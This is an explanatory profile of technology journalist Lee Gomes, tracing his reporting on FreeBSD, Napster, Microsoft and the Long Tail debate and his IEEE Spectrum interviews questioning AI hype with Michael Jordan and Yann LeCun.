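# Lee Gomes: technology journalist at the Wall Street Journal, Forbes and IEEE Spectrum

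## Gomes's career and the publications he wrote for

Lee Gomes is a San Francisco journalist who has written about computing and the internet. He reported for the San Jose Mercury News and then for the Wall Street Journal, where he also wrote a technology column, Portals. He then moved to the business magazine Forbes, and later freelanced for MIT Technology Review, the online magazine Slate and IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He questioned large claims about computing and artificial intelligence in widely read publications.

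Gomes's freelance work led him to AI researchers, and newcomers will need three terms to follow it. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technology changes too fast to foresee. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training uses examples to adjust the weights until the final output is right more often. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

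### From the Mercury News to the Journal

The first firm date in Gomes's career is 2 August 1994, when he finished a memo about the work of Gary Webb, an investigative reporter and his colleague at the Mercury News (Shepard, 1997, *A Hard-Charging Reporter*, American Journalism Review). Webb had been writing about a $44 million contract for Tandem Computers, a San Jose-area firm, to build a database system for California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The system did not work, and Webb partly blamed Tandem. Tandem said his stories contained inaccuracies, and the paper assigned Gomes to look into the complaint.

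Gomes read the material that Webb's next story cited, gathered what other documents he could, and did his own reporting. In a five-page memo, he judged the story wrong on every major point. He accused Webb of quoting people misleadingly, leaving out evidence against his thesis, and reading an ambiguous contract in the one way that suited his conclusion. The Mercury News made minor changes and ran the story on 14 August anyway.

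So the editors did not fully accept Gomes's verdict, and Shepard does not settle who was right about Tandem. She became interested in the memo because of a later controversy over Webb's series "Dark Alliance", on possible CIA involvement in the crack trade in Los Angeles. Other newspapers had criticized the series harshly, and she thought their objections were strikingly similar to those Gomes had raised two years earlier. Webb denied that he had overreached. In the memo, Gomes went back to the documents and looked for what the thesis had left out. It is still a good early example of how he worked, especially because he wrote it for his editors and not for print.

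By the time Shepard's article appeared, in the January/February 1997 issue, Gomes was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Cisco's *Lee Gomes*, an undated author profile, says he worked as a beat reporter covering some of the biggest technology companies and as a columnist. A beat reporter reports the news on a fixed subject, and the judgements in his stories are supposed to come from the people he quotes. A columnist chooses his subject and may argue his own view. Gomes could therefore state an opinion outright in a Portals column, but in a news story it needed support from documents or named people. In his news stories, he often comes close to giving his own opinion.

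### News stories on free software, Napster and Microsoft

Three of his Journal news stories survive in full. All are about technology businesses whose underlying systems or actual leadership differed from what people believed.

Gomes (1999), in *Beyond Linux, Free Systems Do Their Bit to Build Web*, challenged the popular enthusiasm for Linux, a free operating system (the basic program that runs a computer). Linux was then the technology press's favourite, and investors had just rushed to buy shares in Red Hat, a company that sold it. Gomes reported that Yahoo, at the time the busiest site on the web, instead used FreeBSD, running it on about 1,000 computers to serve nearly 80 million people a month. FreeBSD is one of three related free systems that descend from code written at the University of California at Berkeley in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Microsoft's free e-mail service, Hotmail,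 also ran on FreeBSD rather than Microsoft's own Windows NT.

The story also reported Linux's advantages. Gomes cited a recent survey of internet servers in which 31% ran Linux, 24% Windows and nearly 15% one of the Berkeley systems, and Linux was the only major system gaining share. He also quoted David Filo, a co-founder of Yahoo and the story's main source in support of FreeBSD, who said he would choose FreeBSD again but might recommend Linux to someone starting out because it had more energy and resources behind it.

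In the piece, Gomes explained that the Berkeley licence lets people do almost anything with the code, including put it into commercial products, while the Linux licence requires them to make any use of the software freely available to everyone else. This overstates the Linux requirement. Those who distribute the software, or products built from it, must pass on the source code, the instructions that programmers write and edit, but a company that only runs Linux on its own machines has no such obligation. The two licences did differ, though, and the difference became important two years later.

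In the summer of 2000 the subject was Napster, a service through which people swapped music files over the internet without paying for them. The record industry had sued, and Gomes (2000), in *Napster lays claim to New Frontier, but it doesn't want any company*, appeared on 26 July, the day of a federal court hearing on whether to shut the service down. Napster described what its users did as "sharing". Its president, Hank Barry, used the word seven times in his opening statement to Congress that month. Gomes compared this with how the company treated its own property:

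- When the punk band the Offspring sold T-shirts with Napster's logo, Napster sent a cease-and-desist order. It backed off after some websites pointed out the apparent hypocrisy.
- Its licence forbade users to take the program apart to see how it worked. When David Weekly, a Stanford student, posted a description of its internal protocols on his website, Napster demanded that he remove it.
- Chad Boyda wrote Napigator, a program that let people connect to rival servers as well as Napster's. Napster then rewrote its software in a way that stopped Napigator from working properly. The company said it was always rewriting its software and had not aimed at him.
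- AngryCoffee, a music site, used an automatic search program to look through several services at once, Napster among them. Napster blocked its computers two days after the feature started.

Barry answered that there was no contradiction, because Napster respected copyright and disagreed with the music industry only about its scope. On AngryCoffee, he said that automatic search programs slowed Napster's computers. Gomes reported that some of Napster's own engineers thought a well-designed search program would cause no trouble. Gomes also used internal company documents to correct the public picture of who owned Napster. Shawn Fanning, the 19-year-old founder and public face of the company, held less than 10% of the stock, had no senior management position and was not on the board. Insiders said he owned about 6% and his uncle, John Fanning, about 12%. His uncle had at one point owned 70%.

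Readers responded the same day on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, where the discussion *Two-Faced Napster?* (2000) drew more than 200 comments. Several objected that Gomes had blurred trademark and copyright. They said an owner who does not defend a trademark can lose it, whereas a copyright survives neglect, so Napster had little choice about the T-shirts. This fair point weakens Gomes's opening example, but it does not apply to the disputes involving Weekly, Boyda and AngryCoffee, none of which was about a logo. Another reader complained that the article gave no examples of Napster working against outside programs, but it gave three. A Napigator user added evidence for Gomes's side, reporting that Napster's servers had vanished from the program's list that evening.

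One Slashdot commenter raised a stronger objection to the ownership figures, citing a book on start-ups for the claim that founders typically end up with 3% or 4%, which would make Shawn Fanning's 6% generous. His uncle, John Fanning, had told Gomes much the same, and Gomes printed it. If they were right, the figures are not evidence that anyone cheated Shawn, but they still show that a group of experienced investors, not a teenager and his friends, owned most of Napster, as Gomes claimed.

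A year later he wrote about Hotmail again. Microsoft was campaigning against open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change, and above all against Linux. *The campaign against Linux is uphill battle for Microsoft* (Webster, 2001), a summary on the news site Linux Today, describes a mid-June Journal story that criticized some of the company's claims and named firms selling proprietary software for Linux without harming themselves. The following Monday, Webster (2001), in *Microsoft Uses Open-Source Code Despite Denying Use of Such Software*, identified Gomes as the story's writer and reported that he had written another.

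*Is Microsoft secretly using open source?* (Gomes, 2001) describes how Microsoft came to admit that it was still using FreeBSD. Microsoft had said that it removed all FreeBSD from Hotmail in the summer of 2000, and its website carried a long technical paper on the change. On Wednesday 13 June 2001 it again denied that any was left, and the Journal printed the denial on Thursday. Trevor Johnson, a FreeBSD developer in Los Angeles, did not believe it. That evening he checked Hotmail's computers with standard internet monitoring tools and found FreeBSD still running. On Friday, when the Journal asked, Microsoft admitted that he was right. FreeBSD ran the machines that tracked advertising and those that handled DNS, the system that turns a website's name into a numerical address. The same day, volunteers found FreeBSD code in Windows 2000, which Microsoft also confirmed.

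Thursday's article was probably the one on the Linux campaign. If so, Gomes was correcting a false statement that had appeared in his own article four days earlier. He credited Johnson with catching it.

Microsoft's spokesman could not explain the wrong information. He said the remaining machines used FreeBSD only because the company had not yet switched them. As he had with Napster's engineers, Gomes set an insider's account against the official one. A Microsoft employee told him that the company kept FreeBSD on purpose because it was technically better for some jobs, and had decided to rely on it more after many of its websites went down for much of a day in January. This is the most weakly supported part of the story, because it rests on one unnamed employee and nothing else in the article confirms it.

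Microsoft answered the larger charge, inconsistency, by saying that it objected mainly to Linux, whose licence is more restrictive, so using FreeBSD contradicted nothing. This was not absurd, given the difference Gomes himself had explained in 1999. He replied in the article that Microsoft had never before suggested that some kinds of open-source software were benign. He cited a speech by Craig Mundie, a Microsoft vice president, who by Gomes's account said that all open-source software carried security risks and could force intellectual property into the public domain. The charge of inconsistency depends on the word "all", which appears in Gomes's paraphrase and not in the words he quoted, so readers have to trust that he paraphrased Mundie accurately. The finding that Microsoft used the code and had denied doing so at Hotmail does not depend on the paraphrase, because the company admitted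 it.

### Forbes, freelance work and two company profiles

Gomes left the Journal for Forbes. Talking Biz News relayed a Condé Nast Portfolio report on staff leaving the Journal, which named "tech columnist Lee Gomes" among the recent arrivals at Forbes. By then he had gone from reporter to columnist. In his Journal columns he tested claims about the internet economy, and he continued to write columns at Forbes. As a freelancer, he interviewed AI researchers for IEEE Spectrum and wrote about Google's driverless car for MIT Technology Review and Slate.

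Cisco and Nvidia also host author profiles of Gomes. Cisco's profile says he spent nearly two decades writing about technology, much of that time for the Journal. NVIDIA's *Lee Gomes* has the same biography, word for word. Cisco's *Newsroom Authors*, a directory of contributors, lists him with several other people from the business press, including Kristi Essick, who had covered technology for the Journal, and Wendy Tanaka, who had been technology editor at Forbes and an editor at The Network, Cisco's technology news site. Neither profile identifies anything Gomes wrote for the company. Nvidia's shows "0 Published Articles", which may mean that he published nothing there or that the site no longer lists his work.

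### Gaps in the record

There are few biographical sources on Gomes. The two company profiles are undated, so "nearly two decades" does not establish the year he started. Shepard's article shows only that he moved to the Journal between August 1994 and the beginning of 1997.

His articles are also hard to find in full, because much of the Journal's archive is behind a paywall. The Journal already required a subscription in 1999. On the day the FreeBSD story came out, Farber (1999), in *more on bsd and free systems*, forwarded a message from a reader who apologised for sending only snippets for that reason. The full texts of all three news stories survive because other people pasted them into mailing lists.

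Copies of that kind can lose or change a story's headline, byline or source. The FreeBSD story had one headline on the Journal's website and a slightly different one in print, on page B1. A third version, *Free software builds the Web*, has the same text but no byline. Some reposts of his work misspell his surname as "Gomez", so a search under the correct spelling will miss them. One of the angrier comments on the Napster story attributed it to MSNBC, which had only republished it, and Gomes himself wrote to Slashdot to say that it came from the Journal.

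Gomes's 2001 story about Microsoft's use of open source appeared in more than one version. MSNBC, then a joint venture of Microsoft and NBC, ran a text that differed from the Journal's, and the British technology site The Register accused it of doctoring the article. According to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports On MS Using Open Source*, several people at the Journal's website wrote in to say that MSNBC had picked up an early version for syndication. The headlines also differed. The copy that circulated by e-mail came from the technology site ZDNet, and its headline was a question about whether Microsoft was "secretly" using open source, though the body of the article used the word "quietly" instead. The FreeBSD project's press list, which gives Gomes's name, the date and the original address at the Journal, has a headline that presents both Microsoft's use of open source and its denial as facts.

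## How his columns tested claims about the internet economy

Gomes was writing Portals, his Wall Street Journal column, by July 2006 and was still writing it in July 2008. That month, in *Study Refutes Niche Theory Spawned by Web* (2008), he reminded "faithful readers" of what he had told them two years before. He wrote about what people did on the web and the theories others based on it, and he often collected his own data before giving an opinion.

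In 2006, YouTube published almost nothing about its users, so Gomes had a computer collect the public information on its pages. According to MediaPost's *Meet YouTube's Millions Of Users*, he counted 5.1 million videos, then 6.1 million about a month later, and calculated that people had spent 9,305 years on the site since it opened. For another column, he took a job undercover as a web writer. ClickZ's *Plagiarizing for the Engines* reports that his employer there had him lightly edit dozens of plagiarised articles to bring its site more visitors from search engines.

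His column on the book *The Long Tail* is the best documented of his tests, because Gomes, the book's author and a Harvard researcher all argued about it in public within days.

### The column on "The Long Tail"

Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired magazine, published *The Long Tail*, a book based on his 2004 article, in 2006. If every product in a market is ranked by sales and plotted, the curve starts high with a few hits, then drops to a long, low stretch of products that each sell little, called the long tail. A shop has room only for products near the top of the ranking, while a website can offer nearly all of them.

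In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008), Anita Elberse, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School who had helped Anderson with his research, separated two ideas in his book. The first, which nobody disputes, is that catalogues will get longer. The second is that demand will shift towards slower-selling products, because people prefer products close to their own tastes and will buy them once they can find them. The tail would then get fatter as well as longer, and all the slow sellers together may one day outsell the hits.

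Gomes reviewed the book in *It May Be a Long Time Before the Long Tail Is Wagging the Web* on 26 July 2006. The surviving full copy is a repost under the name "Gomez", but *Long Tail (is Not So Big)*, a blog post from the same day, quotes the review's opening argument in the same words.

Gomes started with the statistic that opens the book. Ecast, a music-streaming company, had told Anderson that 98% of its catalogue got at least one play every quarter. Anderson named this the 98 Percent Rule and wrote that it had "turned out to be nearly universal". If he was right, a company could expect to find a customer for almost anything it put online. Gomes asked Ecast for a current figure. In the two years since Anderson had spoken to the company, its catalogue had grown much larger, and the share with no plays in a quarter had risen from 2% to 12%.

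Gomes then checked the rule against other companies. At Rhapsody, another streaming service, 22% of 1.1 million songs had no plays in the March data, and another 19% had only one or two. On Bloglines, a service for reading blogs, 35% of 1.2 million blogs had no subscribers. These comparisons are looser than the Ecast one. Ecast's figure covers a quarter and Rhapsody's apparently covers a single month, so some songs with no plays in March may have been played in January or February. The Bloglines figure measures subscriptions rather than sales.

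The Ecast update is better evidence because it comes from the same company and repeats the same measurement. It refutes a nearly universal rule but does not show that the tail was shrinking. Even if Ecast's catalogue had only doubled, 88% of the new catalogue would be about 1.8 times as many songs as 98% of the old one.

Anderson told Gomes by e-mail that he had mentioned the rule only to show how he became interested in the subject, and added, "I have no idea how broadly it applies today." The most striking possibility the book raised was that sales of slow sellers, which Gomes called misses, could equal or exceed sales of hits. Anderson told him that he had no example of this, and that misses would not outsell hits at Netflix or Amazon, two of his main case studies, for at least another decade. Gomes wrote that none of these qualifications were in the book.

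In the last part of the column, Gomes challenged Anderson's claim that hits were "starting to rule less". He reported that the top 10% of songs got about 90% of plays at Ecast and 86% at Rhapsody, and that the top 10% of blogs had 88% of the subscriptions on Bloglines. Apple did not publish sales data for iTunes, but an unnamed person who had seen it told him that iTunes was "a hits business". Anderson had said that 25% of Amazon's sales came from books a traditional shop would not stock. Gomes reworked that figure and wrote that 2.7% of Amazon's titles produced 75% of its revenue.

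This was the weakest part of Gomes's case, even before Anderson replied. "Starting to rule less" is a claim about change, but each of his percentages describes a single moment, so none of them shows whether the hits had a larger or smaller share a year earlier.

### Anderson's reply

Anderson (2006), in *The Backlash, Chapter 1*, answered on his blog almost at once. He mainly objected to defining hits as a percentage of the catalogue, because an online catalogue can grow without limit, and the same percentage then covers more and more products. In his example, a shop sells 1,000 items, and the top 100 make up half of its sales. After the shop adds 99,000 items, the top 100 make up a quarter of sales, and the next 900 make up another quarter.

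| | 1,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales from the top 100 | 50% | 25% |
| Number of items that make half the sales | 100 | 1,000 |
| Those items as a share of the catalogue | 10% | 1% |

Customers have spread their buying over ten times as many items. Yet the market has become more concentrated by the percentage measure, because 1% of the catalogue now accounts for the same share of sales as 10% did before.

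The objection is sound, and it invalidates Gomes's percentage comparisons, most clearly the one for Amazon. Gomes later explained that Amazon listed 3.7 million books, so its 100,000 best sellers were 2.7% of the total. He had divided Anderson's own number by the size of a very large catalogue, which made the tail look less impressive without adding any information about what people bought. The Rhapsody figure has the same defect, because the top 10% of 1.1 million songs is 110,000 songs, many of which would have counted as misses in a record shop.

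The example does not prove that demand had spread out at any real company. John Dodds, commenting under Anderson's post, pointed out that the sales of the 99,000 new items were an unsupported assumption. Counting a fixed number of top items can also mislead, in the opposite direction. Tan and Netessine (2013) later noted in *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?* that any one product tends to sell less when there are more to choose from. The top 100's share will therefore tend to fall as a catalogue grows, even if customers like hits as much as ever.

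Gomes replied in a letter to the writer Nicholas Carr, who published it on his blog as *Lee Gomes responds to Chris Anderson*. Gomes granted that Anderson had "a very valid point" about measurement, but said his own method was valid too and that he had told readers Anderson rejected it. He had told them this but not why, so they could not judge who was right. Anderson wrote that at least one economist had also warned Gomes about the method. Gomes said the economist had told him the opposite, and neither of them published the correspondence.

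Anderson had less to say against the other findings. He said he had never claimed that misses were already outselling hits. He defined the tail as whatever the dominant physical retailer in a market does not stock, and by that definition it made up 21% to 40% of the market at Rhapsody, Netflix and Amazon. He expected the tail at Rhapsody to equal the head, the products such a retailer does stock, within five years. The question on the book's jacket was only what would happen if the tail caught up.

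That is a fair reading of the jacket, but Anderson had once made the stronger claim. In *How large is the long tail?*, Carr compared the book with the 2004 article, in which Anderson wrote that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles. The book lowered this to about a quarter, from outside the top 100,000. Carr traced the overestimate to an error in an academic study that Anderson had relied on, and gave him credit for documenting the correction on his blog. In 2004 Anderson had presented a tail bigger than the head as a fact about Amazon, and Gomes's column brought out that by 2006 he had no example of one.

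Anderson's post did not mention the Ecast update. When a reader pressed him about it in the comments, he said he had not known that Ecast was still in business. He added that Netflix customers rented 95% of its 60,000 DVDs at least once a quarter, and that he had sent Gomes this figure but Gomes had left it out. Gomes answered in his letter that he had set out to show only that the rule was not universal, not that it was never true. Logically he was right, since a few exceptions refute a universal rule. But the Netflix figure would have shown readers that the rule nearly held for one of the book's main examples.

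He also left out evidence that helped Anderson. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, had told him that online sales were shifting from a pattern in which 20% of products make 80% of sales to one in which 30% make 70%. Gomes said he had cut this for lack of space and considered it one more sign that the change was modest. The change was modest, but it was a shift away from hits, whereas his column had ended by suggesting that the internet might be amplifying them.

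### Elberse's correction and a second column

Gomes had quoted Elberse as finding only a "slight shift" toward the tail in video sales and a rapidly growing number of titles that rarely or never sold. Anderson complained that her data came almost entirely from physical shops. He said both he and Elberse had urged Gomes to make clear that the data did not include Netflix.

Elberse corrected him the next day in the comments on his own blog. She wrote that the data covered online and offline sales separately, so the slight shift was meaningful. Gomes denied that she had urged anything of the kind and said she had only reminded him that her Netflix data was confidential. He also published an e-mail in which she thanked him for "being so careful in quoting me". The evidence supports Gomes on this point, and his column had said that she studied the market "both online and off".

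In a second column a week later, Gomes examined a Netflix figure that seemed to be strong evidence of a move away from hits. Anderson had quoted Reed Hastings, the company's chief executive, as saying that about 70% of its rentals came from its back catalogue and only 30% from new releases. Gomes asked Netflix what "back catalogue" meant. According to the passage quoted in *The Long Tail 8*, part of a chapter-by-chapter critique of Anderson's book, a spokesman told him that it covered everything except the 50 or so DVDs that studios were promoting heavily at the time. It therefore included recent hits such as the second Spider-Man film.

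Gomes concluded that 50 titles made up 30% of all rentals. This is a stronger argument than the percentages in his first column, because it counts titles and does not depend on the size of the catalogue. But he also wrote that 50 titles were eight-tenths of 1% of Netflix's 60,000, when they are eight-hundredths of 1%. The mistake made his case look ten times weaker, and at least one commenter on Slashdot's *The Sometimes Fallacy of The Long Tail* reasoned from the wrong number.

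### The 2008 column and later research

Gomes returned to the subject on 2 July 2008, when Elberse published her findings in Harvard Business Review. Her data covered more than 32 million plays at Rhapsody over three months of 2006. The top 10% of songs accounted for 78% of plays, and the top 1% for 32%. At Quickflix, an Australian service that rented DVDs by post, the top 10% of titles accounted for 48% of rentals.

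These percentages are open to Anderson's old objection. Elberse herself pointed out that 1% of a million songs is still 10,000, equivalent in albums to the entire music stock of a typical Wal-Mart. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted this in *Has "The Long Tail" been refuted?* (2008) and concluded that her data did not really weaken the theory.

Her evidence on change over time is harder to dismiss. She and a colleague, Felix Oberholzer-Gee, followed the weekly sales of nearly 5,500 videos from 2000 to 2005. The number of titles that sold only a few copies in a week almost doubled, while the number that sold none quadrupled. The tail was getting longer and flatter. The number of titles in the top 10% of weekly sales fell by more than half. According to the abstract of their working paper, however, sales of the best-selling videos also fell, and by more than those of other titles.

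Elberse also found that people who rented obscure films tended to watch a lot of films but preferred popular ones. Quickflix customers who took at least one title from the least popular tenth rented 50 videos on average in six months, compared with 20 for those who took a popular one. Only 8% of these customers' rentals came from the least popular tenth, while about a third came from the most popular tenth. They also gave obscure films lower ratings.

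Gomes took Elberse's article as support for his earlier scepticism. He described *The Long Tail* as a "partly true, modestly interesting, tech-friendly idea" that Anderson had inflated, and suggested, without offering evidence, that it had spread because it flattered people in the technology industry. He left out Elberse's finding that sales had shifted measurably toward the tail. He reported that she and Anderson measured hits differently but, as in 2006, didn't explain how. He wrote that the article "pushes back" against the theory, which is milder than the headline's "refutes".

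Anderson was gracious this time. Gawker's *Let's All Step On The Long Tail* quotes him as saying the paper "looks rock solid", though he still thought Elberse's definitions of head and tail explained why her results differed from his.

Later research partly supported both Gomes and Anderson. In *A Longer Tail?*, Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith compared Amazon's book sales in 2000 and 2008, using similar samples of titles. Books ranked below about 15,000th place sold more copies in 2008 than books of the same rank had in 2000, while more popular books sold fewer, as Anderson had predicted. They estimated that books outside the top 100,000 made up 36.7% of Amazon's sales in 2008. That is well above the quarter given in Anderson's book, but the hits still sold considerably more, as Gomes had said.

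The estimate depends heavily on the method. In earlier work, the researchers had assumed that sales fall at a constant rate down the ranking, which would have put the tail at 82.6% in the 2008 data. They replaced that assumption because sales of the most obscure books fall faster. They also estimated that access to books ordinary shops did not stock was worth $3.93 billion to $5.04 billion more to buyers in 2008 than they paid. Neither Gomes nor Anderson had argued about this benefit, which can be large even if hits still outsell everything else.

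Tan and Netessine cited Gomes's Ecast figure as evidence that new products can appear faster than customers discover them. They then tested both ways of counting on 100 million ratings that Netflix users gave to 17,770 films between 2000 and 2005. When they counted a fixed number of titles, as Anderson preferred, demand fell for both the hits and the most obscure films. When they used percentages, the share of the top 20% rose from 86% to 90%. They limited the effect of the growing catalogue by leaving out films that nobody was currently rating, a precaution Gomes had not taken. However, their data recorded ratings, not rentals, so a film that many people rented but few rated would look less popular than it was.

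## How he questioned AI researchers about hype and the Singularity

Gomes could check the long tail against sales figures, but many claims about AI were harder to check because they concerned the future or a likeness to the human brain. He put these claims to people who built the systems. He did so at greatest length in two IEEE Spectrum interviews, with Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, in October 2014, and with Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, in 2015. His questions often included his own opinions, which the researchers did not always accept.

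### Comparisons with the brain

By 2002, Gomes had doubts about comparing minds to computers. The blog post *WSJ on Artificial Intelligence* (2002) quotes a Journal piece in which he advised people curious about how the mind works to ignore computers and study "the gray stuff inside our heads".

In *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, Gomes (2014) told Jordan that computer scientists describing the brain make "horribly reductionist statements that you would never hear from neuroscientists". Jordan refused to generalise about either profession, but said that nobody knows how neurons store information or compute, and that finding the deep principles could take decades or even centuries. He called it "patently false" that deep learning draws on an understanding of how the brain works.

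Gomes then complained about engineers who call parts of their chips "neurons" and "synapses". He considered this "an incredible abuse of language", because a real neuron is a living cell of enormous complexity. Jordan answered that he wanted to be careful, and separated two things that Gomes had run together. In deep learning, "neuron" is shorthand for one of the network's units, which passes its weighted sum through a fixed curve. With inputs *x* and weights *w*, for example:

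output = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Here *b* is another number that training adjusts. Jordan pointed out that logistic regression, a statistical procedure from the 1950s, has the same form and had nothing to do with neurons. Some chip designers, however, were trying to imitate brain circuits. Jordan objected less to their vocabulary than to their lack of a plan. They were building a structure with no method for learning from data, hoping that somebody would later find a use for it.

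Jordan's best evidence was back propagation, the technique behind most of deep learning's success. During training, a signal travels backwards from the output through the layers and changes the weights. Jordan thought it "pretty clear" that the brain doesn't do this, so the field had advanced by moving away from biology. But when Gomes asked whether he would ban the brain as a model for computing, he said no. In the 1980s, thinking about the brain had helped researchers move beyond machines that carry out one instruction at a time.

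When Jordan said that the media sometimes go beyond what researchers have achieved, Gomes objected that academics are often "desperate for people to write stories about them". Jordan conceded, "Yes, it's a partnership."

LeCun also disliked flattering comparisons, though as one of the founders of deep learning he had more reason than Jordan to welcome them. When Gomes asked for his least favourite description of deep learning, he chose "It works just like the brain." He said it gave the subject an aura of magic and led people to make false claims. AI had already gone through several "winters", periods of lost confidence, because people had promised what they could not deliver. Gomes had noticed that LeCun spoke of "units" rather than "neurons", and LeCun confirmed that he did not claim to be modelling the brain. Nicholas Carr, who had earlier published Gomes's letter about *The Long Tail*,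 printed extracts from the interview in *Brains, real and metaphorical*.

The blog post *What can a Deep Learning system do that other machine learning systems can't do?* (2015) quotes a further extract. In it, LeCun explained that earlier, "shallow" systems could recognise images only if someone first designed a way to pick out the useful features, which is difficult and slow, or if the system was impractically large. Gomes remarked that this was not an easy explanation, so reporters end up saying something else. "That it's like the brain," LeCun said, finishing the sentence.

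In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *L'apprentissage Profond*, LeCun (2016) said engineers should take inspiration from the brain without copying it. His example was Clément Ader, a French inventor who modelled his aircraft on the bat. One of Ader's aircraft left the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew. The same distinction appears in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where James Manyika interviewed LeCun and introduced his best-known networks as "biologically inspired", a description that goes no further than what LeCun had accepted in 2015.

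The criticism of brain comparisons still holds in 2026. Today's largest models consist of the same weighted sums, and developers still train them by backpropagation. But a system can do difficult work without resembling a brain, so the criticism was never a reason to expect little of deep learning.

### Chips modelled on the brain

Gomes returned to the chip designers in a long article, *The neuromorphic chip's make-or-break moment* (2017). Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons connect and communicate. An ordinary chip consists of logic gates, each of which turns two inputs into a 0 or a 1 in step with a central clock. A neuromorphic chip instead has "spiking neurons", each of which counts incoming electrical pulses and sends out its own if enough arrive within a set time. The chips save power mainly because their neurons are active only when pulses arrive.

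Gomes had called this vocabulary an abuse of language three years earlier, but now he used it himself. He introduced the spiking neuron with the phrase "what researchers call" and put quotation marks around "neurons" when he described the million on IBM's TrueNorth chip. Elsewhere he wrote about chips and their neurons without quotation marks.

He reported from a workshop at IBM's laboratory in Almaden, California, and drew much of his criticism of the technology from its supporters. Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project at the University of Manchester, said there was a lot of hype and no compelling large-scale use in which the chips beat the alternative. Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo worried that the field would waste the excitement on "toy problems". Demonstrations at the time included simple robots that followed a mountain trail or rolled over squares of a chosen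 colour.

By Gomes's account, the chips had no clear use until deep learning came along. Researchers then found that the chips could run deep-learning networks, perhaps with much less power, and hoped to put them first in data centres and later in phones. But deep learning mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which simple, conventional circuits do well, and Nvidia and Google were already making such circuits. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told Gomes that the energy advantage disappeared after accounting for TrueNorth's lower accuracy. Gomes made clear that Dally worked for a competitor, but Brian Van Essen of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose group had used TrueNorth, also said that moving networks onto it was still a challenge.

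The headline on IEEE Spectrum's website was *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*. Gomes ended the article with a similar choice between success and obscurity, but he had also reported a third possibility. Bruno Olshausen of Berkeley thought the chips might one day produce better AI than deep learning could, and Furber was more confident that they would help scientists study the brain than that they would sell.

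Furber guessed, with 80% confidence, that low-power neuromorphic parts for phones were five years away, which meant 2022. Phones did begin to run deep learning without a remote server, but they used conventional chips, which also still do nearly all the work in data centres. Gomes had correctly identified the established companies' advantage. He also asked whether spiking is central to how the mind works or an accident of biology, and nobody knows yet.

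### Big data and chance

Much of the Jordan interview was about big data, or drawing conclusions from very large collections of records. Jordan's main argument was statistical. A table might have a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as age, job or city. An analyst looking for the causes of heart attacks can test single columns, but also combinations, such as living in Beijing, cycling to work and doing a certain job. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns, and some will fit the outcome by luck.

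If a table covers 20 patients and one column records coin tosses, the chance that the column exactly matches their heart-attack record is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. Among ten million such columns, about ten would match. Combining columns makes it easy to reach such numbers, because 30 yes-or-no columns form about a billion different sets, and 266 form roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Each new column doubles the number of sets, while each new patient only halves the chance that a meaningless pattern fits.

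Jordan exaggerated when he said that some combination would "predict perfectly any outcome". A rule that requires a person to meet every condition on a list would rarely sort thousands of patients without a mistake. More flexible rules can, though, and an imperfect match is enough to mislead a doctor or an advertiser.

Jordan proposed attaching error bars, which show a range of uncertainty, to every prediction and controlling the error rate across all the hypotheses an analyst tries. If an analyst runs 100 independent tests for effects that do not exist, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. He said that statisticians had many of the necessary ideas but that turning them into reliable engineering would take decades.

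Gomes brought up health care, where "every third story" seemed to promise clinical insights almost automatically. Jordan did not entirely agree with him, saying one could be neither a complete sceptic nor a complete optimist, because some fraction of the findings would be useful. But without error bars, he said, nobody would know which fraction, so acting on the findings was "partial roulette".

When Gomes asked what would happen if the field did not change course, Jordan forecast a "big-data winter". He said that within two to five years people would say, "The whole big-data thing came and went. It died. It was wrong." Money for data analysis would then become very hard to get, he said, even though the field was real and needed.

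Ten years earlier, in a Portals column titled *When Pundits Predict Tech's Future*, Gomes (2004) made fun of forecasts that could not be proved wrong. He compared a San Jose panel, where four Silicon Valley figures named the coming year's trends, to a newspaper astrology column. One of them, the venture capitalist John Doerr, suggested that the internet had been "underhyped". Gomes wrote that pundits like such questions because they can't lose. Either side could cite the airlines, which had adopted the internet eagerly and were in terrible financial shape.

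Jordan made a better kind of forecast, with a deadline and an observable outcome, but it was wrong. The five years ended in October 2019, and well before then Gomes reported, in the 2017 chip article, that deep learning had "basically taken over the computer industry". Deep learning depends on large collections of data, and LeCun had told him that a system needed a few million labelled examples and that collecting more was still the surest way to improve results. The phrase "big data" did go out of fashion, but the funding continued. Jordan's statistical warning does not depend on his forecast. An analyst who searches enough combinations in 2026 will find false patterns just as easily, and language models still give wrong answers without reliably indicating how likely they are to be wrong.

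### Jordan's objection to the headline

Jordan objected to the published interview in a post titled *Big Data, Hype, the Media and Other Provocative Words to Put in a Title* on a Berkeley laboratory's blog. Bob, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, took Jordan's side and cited the case as a reason to mistrust journalists. Gomes answered in the comments that he had recorded the conversation, typed and edited a transcript and sent it to Jordan, who returned it with a few minor corrections. Jordan had approved everything except the headline and the opening paragraph, which he had not seen. Gomes wrote the opening, and an editor at the magazine wrote the headline.

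Jordan disputed the article's framing, not the transcript. Gomes quoted Jordan's admission that the main part, at least, was "in my own words". Jordan asked readers to guess the contents from the title and first paragraph, then compare their guesses with the interview. Gomes described this as a complaint about "a few words in the headline", which is too narrow, because Jordan also objected to the first paragraph, which Gomes wrote.

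The comparison that Jordan asked for gives a mixed result:

| Subject | Gomes's opening paragraph | Jordan in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Big data | Overeager use will probably cause catastrophes like "a national epidemic of collapsing bridges" | Careless analysts will sometimes solve real problems and sometimes make "disastrously bad decisions" |
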